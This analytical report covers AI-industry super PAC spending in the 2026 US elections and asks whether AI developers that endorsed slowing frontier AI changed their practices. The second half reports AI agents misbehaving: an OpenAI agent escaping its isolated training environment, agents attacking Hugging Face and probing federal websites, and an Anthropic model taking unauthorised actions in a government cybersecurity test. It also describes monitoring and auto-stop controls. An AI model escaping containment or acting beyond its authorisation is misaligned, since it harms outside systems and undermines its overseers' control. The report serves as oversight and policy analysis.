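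Bores lost despite having more AI money behind him, but Bloomberg's $10 million made the two sides about even in total outside money. That sum was far above the limit for gifts to a candidate, so it must have gone to an independent group. If that group spent it all, outside groups spent about $18 million to beat Bores or elect Lasher, and nearly $19 million to support Bores.

AI may also have mattered less to voters than to donors. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. Both leading candidates had sponsored the same AI law, so voters who cared about AI had little reason to choose between them on that issue.

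### What advertising can do in a close race

Experiments on political advertising help to weigh these explanations. The political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran the largest set, 59 survey experiments on about 34,000 people, during the 2016 presidential campaign. They compared people who watched real campaign advertisements with people who watched an unrelated commercial, and published the results in 2020 in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*.

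On average, an advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved their choice of candidate by about 0.7 percentage points, an effect small enough to be due to chance. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and it made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group paid for the advertisement.

Suppose an advertisement against Bores had that 0.7-point effect on everyone who voted. The published count implies about 102,600 votes, so Bores would have lost around 720. If all of those voters went to Lasher, that would have added about 1,440 votes to Lasher's margin, about a third of the actual 4,284. To account for the whole margin, the advertising would have had to move 2.1% of voters from Bores to Lasher, three times as many.

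That is possible, because there are good reasons to expect larger effects in a primary. Nearly everyone in 2016 already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and most voters supported their party. In a primary, the candidates belong to the same party and many voters know little about them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections was zero, but they found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries. In 2022, John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising had much larger effects in lower-level elections than in presidential ones.

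Voters also see the same advertisement many times, though each repeat presumably has less effect than the first viewing. But the effects fade. In 2006 Alan Gerber and three colleagues got a Texas governor's campaign to randomise where and when it ran about $2 million of early advertising. Support for the governor rose where the advertisements ran but soon fell back. Think Big's attacks in December and January had probably lost most of their direct effect by late June, though they may have shaped what journalists and rival candidates said about Bores for months.

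All of this applies equally to the advertisements *for* Bores. If attack and positive advertising work about equally well, and his side spent more than twice as much as Think Big, then he would probably have done worse if every AI group had stayed out of the race. Think Big could still have decided the result if Public First would have spent its money anyway, but Public First was in the race largely because Think Big was.

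Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) describes the race where AI money is most likely to have saved a seat, and that money came from the side that wants more regulation. In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who led her primary by a little more than 1,000 votes before a recount and kept her nomination. If about 500 people had switched sides, the lead would have vanished. An advertisement with a 0.7-point effect would move 500 people if it reached about 71,000 people who voted, and $1.6 million is enough to show it to each of them many times.

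Leading the Future's best examples are in Texas, where its Republican committee, American Mission, backed three candidates who won nominations in crowded primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the committee had spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober by late February, nearly half of all advertising on his behalf, and about $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann. In an open primary with many unfamiliar names, doubling a candidate's advertising could plausibly matter. But the network may also have picked people who were already likely to win. Because the spending wasn't randomised, the results alone can't show how much it helped.

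### How to read a win rate

Super PACs prefer to be judged by their win rate. After the November 2026 elections, Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White's count differs slightly, and she groups the races by how close they were.

| Races in which Fairshake spent | Won | Total | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
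| Either side could win | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

The overall figure mostly measures how many candidates in safe seats Fairshake chose to support. If it had given $10,000 to another 100 certain winners, its win rate would have risen to 96% without changing any result.

The 56% win rate is no sign of influence, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the 18 close races would get at least ten right about 41% of the time. A much higher rate wouldn't have proved influence either, since a shrewd committee can pick candidates who are gaining ground. The win rate also counts a $50,000 race the same as a $64 million one. Measured by money, Fairshake did badly, with about half of its $154.5 million going to the losing side.

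A committee's record in competitive races also depends on how "competitive" is defined. In *Election results*, White counts a general-election race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party. A committee that wanted a better record could also count races in the next category, those rated "likely" to go one way.

Candidates backed by the AI networks also won most of their primaries, but the win rates alone are little evidence that the money changed who was elected. By early July, CNBC reported, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters, a win rate of 96% in the races decided. Public First had won ten out of 11, losing only the race in which it backed Bores. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI committees mostly support sitting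 members of Congress, who nearly always win.

### Separating AI money from crypto money

The headline claim about 2026 is that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million and did terribly. Crypto super PACs spent about $170 million of that. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That total includes spending by committees on both sides of the argument over regulation.

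Combining the two industries' results can be very misleading. The morning after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side crypto and AI backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. About $64 million of that was crypto money spent to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Brown's win was a major defeat for Fairshake but had nothing to do with AI.

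The Illinois primaries in March are a smaller example. Brown (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that the two industries mostly lost. Fairshake had the largest loss, spending more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination. AI money was prominent in one House race, where Think Big spent over $1 million to support Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which belongs to the other AI network, spent about $1 million against him, and he lost. He may have lost because of that spending or because voters did not want him.

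By late October, Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending, about $3 million, had gone to contested general-election races. In those races, Leading the Future spent money on only one candidate, Darline Graham in South Carolina.

White's list of competitive races includes smaller AI committees as well as the two networks, and some of the money below dates from the primaries.

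| Race | AI-linked spending | Spender | November result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Public First | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
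| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | Buckhout lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $612,000 against Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Mainly Alliance for a Better Future | Marshall lost |
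| Colorado 8th District | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | You Can Push Back | Rutinel won |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | Ricketts won |

AI groups spent about $7.6 million on losing sides in these races and $2.5 million on winning ones. Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million, which would raise the share spent on losing sides. In Kansas, an advertisement from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it for their own benefit.

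Democrats won 11 of White's 12 decided races, so a candidate's party predicted the result far better than any super PAC's support did, and the table shouldn't be read as voters' verdict on AI. In the table, Leading the Future and Alliance for a Better Future backed only Republicans and lost every race. Public First backed a Republican who lost in Alabama and opposed one who lost in Colorado. A Democrat also took a Senate seat in Kansas, where AI groups had spent almost nothing, which shows that Republicans in 2026 could lose seats that looked safe without AI groups' money playing a part.

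The effect of some of the networks' other spending is harder to judge. More than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state-level races by August, according to Jenkins. Leading the Future also spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, and pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds, the Republican front-runner for governor of Florida. Public First ran ads for Donalds too, praising his apparent opposition to overriding state AI laws. The two networks want opposite things, so Donalds can't be a reliable ally to both. In the same period, he announced federal legislation to regulate data centres.

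The Tech Oversight Project has collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs, and most of them don't discuss AI. That is a reasonable way to elect a sympathetic candidate, but it means that a victory doesn't show whether voters like the industry's policies.

### Whether the money frightens lawmakers

The committees may care more about what other politicians learn from a race than about who wins it. Molly White, who tracks the money, told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that a major aim of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. According to Kovacevich, Leading the Future is warning politicians that they will become targets if they push for regulation without the industry, while Public First is telling them they can count on help if they do.

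Bores gave the same warning during the campaign, saying the spending would deter state legislators and members of Congress from trying to rein in the industry (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). He had an interest in saying so, because the warning was also the best reason to vote for him.

Deterrence is plausible, because it seems to have worked for the crypto industry after 2024. In June 2025, seven months after Brown's defeat, 18 Democratic senators voted for a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. CNBC presents the law as a result of Fairshake's spending. But we can't tell from the votes which senators feared that spending. Some may have thought the rules were sensible, and others may have expected the bill to pass anyway and wanted to shape it.

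Nobody seems to have documented a lawmaker who dropped or softened an AI bill for fear of a super PAC. The closest case is Hochul's weakening of the RAISE Act, but she was also facing Trump's order against state AI laws, and the network had directed its money at Bores's race.

Several politicians supported AI regulation, contrary to what the network would have wanted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, kept defending AI safety rules after the White House pressed him to drop a transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs by name in his campaign for the state Senate, won in June, and promised to continue. Lasher kept supporting AI regulation after seeing what happened to Bores. By the autumn, Sledge told The Intercept, general-election candidates were competing to appear more supportive of AI safety and regulation.

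These people are not a fair sample, though, because legislators who defy the industry make news, and there is no record of those who quietly decide not to sponsor a bill. Fiefia and Lasher also had less to fear than Bores, since Leading the Future did not run as large a campaign against either of them.

Researchers could use public records of bills and candidacies to test whether the campaign against Bores frightened other state legislators. Those who plan to run for Congress have much more to fear from a federal super PAC than those who plan to stay where they are. If the campaign did frighten people, the first group should have become less likely than the second to sponsor frontier AI bills after November 2025, when the network named Bores as a target. Researchers would have to account for ambitious legislators also being more willing to follow public opinion, which was moving against AI.

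A survey of legislators would be a poorer test. Few would admit to being scared, and those who wanted campaign finance reform might exaggerate.

The threat also depends on what the target's allies do. Bores ended up with more AI money supporting him than opposing him, and he became nationally known. A legislator considering an AI bill in 2027 might conclude that attacks from one network bring in donations from the other. But Public First can't spend $13 million on everyone Leading the Future threatens, so the first legislators attacked have the most reason to expect that help.

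### When support becomes a liability

Some evidence suggests that AI money hurts the candidates it is meant to help. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by the polling firm Data for Progress, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew was backed by an AI super PAC, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance, which competes with Leading the Future, commissioned the poll.

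The wording probably inflates the result. People who are told one unflattering fact and asked whether it bothers them will usually say that it does. In a real election the same voters also know the candidate's party, and most of them won't vote for the other party because of a donor. They may never learn about the donor, because the advertisements seldom mention AI. A conjoint experiment that varied the party, policies and backers of imaginary candidates would better estimate how many votes candidates lose when AI money supports them.

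Opponents can supply the missing information. In South Carolina the Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". Graham, Leading the Future's biggest bet in a competitive general election, lost. The nickname was well chosen, since voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. But it may not have decided the race, because many Republicans elsewhere lost without such a nickname.

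Both networks spent far less on the general election than on the primaries, and put most of that money into seats where the result was not in doubt. They acted as if they thought their support had become unwelcome, and The Intercept says they were probably responding to a public backlash. Another possible explanation is that they were following Fairshake's model, which includes inexpensive support for sure winners. But Fairshake itself spent tens of millions of dollars on close races that autumn, while Leading the Future left most of its remaining money unspent.

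Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still finished the campaign with just over $20 million, more than twice what it had spent against Bores.

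## Have the companies that endorsed a slowdown changed what they do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some training since September 2026. Google and SpaceXAI do not seem to have delayed anything. None of the four has accepted a limit on its pace that anyone outside the company could enforce.

### From the July letter to the November appeals

Employees of AI developers asked for a way to slow AI before most of their bosses did. On 28 July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and the number of signatories passed 1,200 within a day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed,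 and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause".

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks shortly after disclosing its models' attack on Hugging Face, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August. About two weeks after that report, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by a British government institute. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the July letter for these pauses, but the incidents are enough to explain them. Both pauses came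 before the September endorsements, so they don't show that anyone kept a promise made in September.

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned about the industry. According to Berkowitz, legislators were soon urging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier developer, setting common limits for developers in democracies, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Three competitors backed him within nine hours, though they did not all agree to the same thing.

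| Who | What he said on 12 September | What it committed his company to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace" | Admitting embedded evaluators, whatever others do |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We need to pace the frontier" | Matching Anthropic's access for evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | Nothing specific, since the details "need working through" |

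Nobody in the table agreed to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting, and Altman said that progress would remain rapid. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, which asked for much more, though Berkowitz presents his support this time as a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, but Sundar Pichai runs both Google and Alphabet, so Hassabis's endorsement is weaker evidence of company policy than the other three.

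President Trump did not want a slowdown. The United States would not be "putting on brakes", he told reporters later in September, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. On 29 September he instead got six companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks on frontier models:

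1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. A separate internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may train. Meta and Nvidia also signed it, though their chief executives had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

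The developers renewed their appeals on 30 November, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes what each asked for. Amodei outlined a federal law that would let the government block training or releases. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

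OpenAI's proposal was the least finished. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. Amodei's outline at least names a waiting period and an authority. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and "no real enforcement".

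### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic says it has delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from a large amount of text and other data. Anthropic wants the time to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. Constantin (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

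Several outlets reported the delay, including Axios in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but they all relied on Amodei's second essay. Anthropic had not published a date for this training run before 30 November, so nobody outside the company could have noticed a missed date. Anthropic postponed the run before it started, although the title of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggests that it paused a run already under way. The delay is probably real, because hundreds of employees would know if it weren't, and the evaluators now working inside the company could presumably check.

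Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its nearest competitor by three months, one six-week delay would use up nearly half that lead, and two would use up nearly all of it. He also wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

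That assumes a six-week delay to pretraining makes the finished model six weeks late, which it may not. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so a run started in January may be more efficient than one started in November. Anthropic would probably also keep using its chips. It could serve customers, do safety research or train its existing models further, and further training would keep raising capabilities. To judge the delay, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic used its chips during those six weeks.

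Anthropic has announced other changes too, and some of them affect the pace of development much more directly than others.

| Anthropic's measure | Does it slow frontier development? |
| --- | --- |
| Delay the next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Yes, by up to six weeks |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models | Yes, slightly |
| Move dozens of technical staff, and now more than 100 others, to safety and security work | Probably, depending on how many remain |
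| Hold back general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Not directly, since the company can still use the models itself |
| Admit embedded evaluators | No, but they can verify the rest |

The staff moves look costly, because they include several of the most senior people who had been making models more capable. But Anthropic's products also need security engineers and well-behaved models, so the company gets some commercial benefit from the change. (It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security from April, months before Amodei called for pacing.)

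Holding back releases gives up revenue, but it does little to slow research and may even widen the gap between what Anthropic has and what everyone else can use. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. If they are right, withholding those models is ordinary caution about a dangerous product. When Amodei asked for limits, Anthropic was still building and testing more capable models than it sold. That same day, it disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards.

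The 14-day wait is the best measure of how far Anthropic will go on its own, because Amodei has asked Congress to require the same kind of wait for 60 to 90 days. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it may grow longer. It began weeks after Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research dramatically enough to meet a threshold the company had set, which is the situation the wait is meant to address.

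Anthropic has also kept the promise it made on 12 September. Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun work. He is the only leader of the four companies who made a specific, unconditional promise that day and has since reported carrying it out. The evaluators' usefulness depends on what they may publish and whether Anthropic would let them stay after an embarrassing report.

Anthropic was in a better position to take these steps than most of its competitors. Karpf noted in September that it was winning the race and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. A leader that gives up six weeks is still likely to be near the front. The delay may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were losing.

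### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped training its latest models on 25 September, thirteen days after Altman endorsed pacing. Earlier that day it had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. In one case they found keys to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Constantin links the pause to a different incident, in which an agent escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was training it.

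This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. By one measure it was a bigger step than Anthropic's delay, because OpenAI interrupted work on its most capable models, while Anthropic postponed a run that had not started. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but did not quantify it.

OpenAI also stopped in response to an emergency, after its agents misbehaved, which is different from deciding to develop AI more slowly. Amodei says that Anthropic's November delay, unlike its pause in the summer, had nothing to do with any incident. If so, it is the only known case in which one of the four companies slowed down in advance, which is what pacing is supposed to mean. In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had told Nolan that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier,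 not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI decides when to resume training after such a pause, and needs no outside body's agreement. It told Condon that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems appeared. The company has introduced a more predictable rule for smaller problems. Since the Hugging Face attack, its monitoring tools are supposed to alert safety staff within 30 minutes to worrying activity by a model, and to stop the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. This is good engineering, but it would slow development only if the alerts were frequent.

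Other things OpenAI did that month are hard to reconcile with a slower pace. On 29 September, the day Brockman signed the White House accord for the company, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent in everyday life, including a personal assistant. Basu adds that, on the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those decisions came before Altman's endorsement, so they don't show that he broke his word, though they do show why people might want more than a promise from him.

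Altman also put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public, saying the company had too much safety work to do. The delay relieves some pressure to impress investors every quarter. But at the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors paying that price expect rapid growth.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match the access Anthropic gives outside evaluators. OpenAI had already brought in outside groups, including METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Investigators who arrive after an incident cannot check whether the company is keeping to a slower schedule, but evaluators who work in its offices and have access to its systems might be able to. OpenAI does not seem to have announced that any such evaluators have started.

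### Google and SpaceXAI

Google has said little about what it would do differently. It signed the accord, which commits it to an outside auditor, and Hassabis has endorsed two appeals, but the company does not seem to have announced a paused training run, a postponed model or embedded evaluators. On 29 November, the day before the second round of appeals, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on this use of AI to improve AI. Google may have done it carefully, but it advertised the result instead of treating it as a reason to slow down.

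The three training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 all followed alarming behavior by their models. Google may have stayed silent because it had fewer such incidents to respond to. It may also have slowed some work privately. Neither possibility would meet Amodei's test, since he called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*".

There is even less evidence that SpaceXAI has changed what it does. Musk agreed with Amodei, suggested that developers test one another's models, and signed the accord. His company had just finished the first stage of training its next model when he endorsed pacing, and it has not said that it delayed the rest. VandeHei and Allen mention no new appeal from him on 30 November either.

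In Musk's defence, the leading developers set the pace of frontier AI, so a company that is behind can slow down without slowing the frontier. A unilateral delay would hurt SpaceXAI a lot and achieve very little. The company could still let in evaluators or publish its training schedule, which would hurt it much less.

### Lobbying, donations and computing power since September

Public records so far contain almost no evidence of whether the four companies changed their lobbying. The latest quarterly reports cover July to September, and Amodei's essay came out less than three weeks before that period ended. So even a big third-quarter increase, like the one the watchdog POGO described, mostly reflects what companies wanted before the endorsements.

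Their public positions are a better guide for now. Amodei has proposed principles for a law but not a bill, and the bills he has specifically backed since September are on export controls. Those would restrain Chinese developers and Nvidia but not limit Anthropic's own pace. OpenAI has asked for international technical standards and now for limits on superintelligence, but it has not endorsed a bill that Congress could vote on. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed would force a pause, and both companies have more or less ruled out a pause. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

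Brockman's position is the oddest. Exactly a year before Amodei's essay, he and his wife gave Leading the Future their $25 million, and now he has endorsed a call for limits. He may have changed his mind, and the network has endorsed some state safety laws since the donation. But it still had about $20 million after the election, a good part of it probably from the Brockmans. Brockman could say publicly that he wants the network to spend that money on candidates who support limits, or at least not to spend it against them.

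Amodei's and Anthropic's donations match their statements better, since the money went to a network that supports stricter regulation. The donations also came before September, so they are evidence of a consistent position rather than a change. Google's main political ties are to NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which it helps fund. The CCIA campaigned to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. Neither association appears to have endorsed pacing, and Google does not appear to have distanced itself from them on the issue.

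A company that plans to slow down should need fewer chips, so a fall in new orders would be strong evidence of a slowdown. None of the measures that Constantin lists at Anthropic would reduce its purchases. But continued buying is weak evidence about a company's sincerity, because developers also need chips to serve customers and do safety research. They also sign contracts for data centres years before they use them, so the capacity that arrives in late 2026 mostly reflects decisions made in 2024 and 2025.

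### Whether a company can slow down alone

The developers say they have done roughly what a company can do by itself. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI and Google would overtake it, the most capable models would come from companies that had not stopped, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to argue for safety. Experts told Nolan in July that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors. Amodei concludes that only a law can make everyone comply. On this view, the companies can sincerely ask for a slowdown without slowing down alone, just as a factory owner can sincerely want a law against pollution but decline to be the only one who pays for filters.

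Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. The dare has some merit, because both companies have repeatedly shown that they can slow down alone when they choose to. OpenAI has halted training twice, and Anthropic has halted it once and postponed another run. Both are still in business and still competing. A company that believes its products could escape human control within a year or so might also be expected to accept a serious commercial loss to prevent it.

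Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge with a six-week delay. On 30 November Sacks repeated his charge that the plan was regulatory capture, this time arguing that small companies could not afford its fixed costs. He may be right about the costs, but he had offered voluntary pacing as the test of sincerity, and the delay should count as some evidence that Anthropic is sincere.

Competition is a good excuse for not stopping for six months, since stopping would put a company behind. But a company could publish the planned start of each large training run in advance, admit evaluators, and avoid funding groups that fight the rules it says it wants without falling behind, so competition is a poor excuse for not doing so. On these last three measures, Anthropic has done the most and SpaceXAI the least, while OpenAI has promised more than it has reported doing.

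Anthropic could make its voluntary 14-day wait slightly harder to break by writing it into the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. It could do this without an act of Congress or talks with a competitor. Amodei says the company hopes to formalise its new steps over time. The fine for breaking the plan would be trivial for Anthropic, and the company could later drop the promise, but it would have to do so publicly.

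A conditional promise would be more powerful but legally riskier. Anthropic could announce that it would wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google did the same, which would remove much of the danger of going first. However, American regulators have treated such public offers as unlawful invitations to collude. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only competitor. This legal risk gives developers a good reason to want the government's help, but it does not explain why they have not taken the steps they could take alone.

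### Records that will show more

The first test comes in January 2027, when Anthropic is due either to begin pretraining or to extend the delay. If it begins, it should be able to say what it improved during the delay and who checked the improvements. An extension would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than the original six-week delay, because competitors would have had time to take advantage of the delay.

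Lobbying reports for October to December, including those from NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, are due on 20 January. They do not state which side a company took, so they are most useful for bills that the company has also endorsed by name. If OpenAI reports heavy lobbying on a frontier safety bill but has never said publicly whether it supports the bill, that would be worth asking about. Super PACs' year-end reports, due by 31 January, will show whether the Brockmans gave Leading the Future more money after OpenAI endorsed pacing.

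New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect in January, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Together with California's reports, it should make it harder for developers to choose when the public hears about an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose when the public heard about their pauses in the summer.

Stock market filings would reveal the most about computing power. Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A listed company must regularly publish its large spending commitments, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Alphabet already publishes these figures, but its totals combine frontier AI with search and cloud computing. OpenAI's decision to stay private for longer, which Altman presented as a safety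 measure, also postpones those disclosures.

Testimony to Congress in 2027 could fill some of the remaining gaps, because legislators can ask about things that companies don't have to report on any form. Knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime, so testimony is stronger evidence than a claim in an essay. It would be useful to ask when the company originally planned to start its latest training run, when it actually started, and what it used the chips for in between. Legislators could also ask which bills the company's lobbyists, and the associations it pays, asked members of Congress to oppose.
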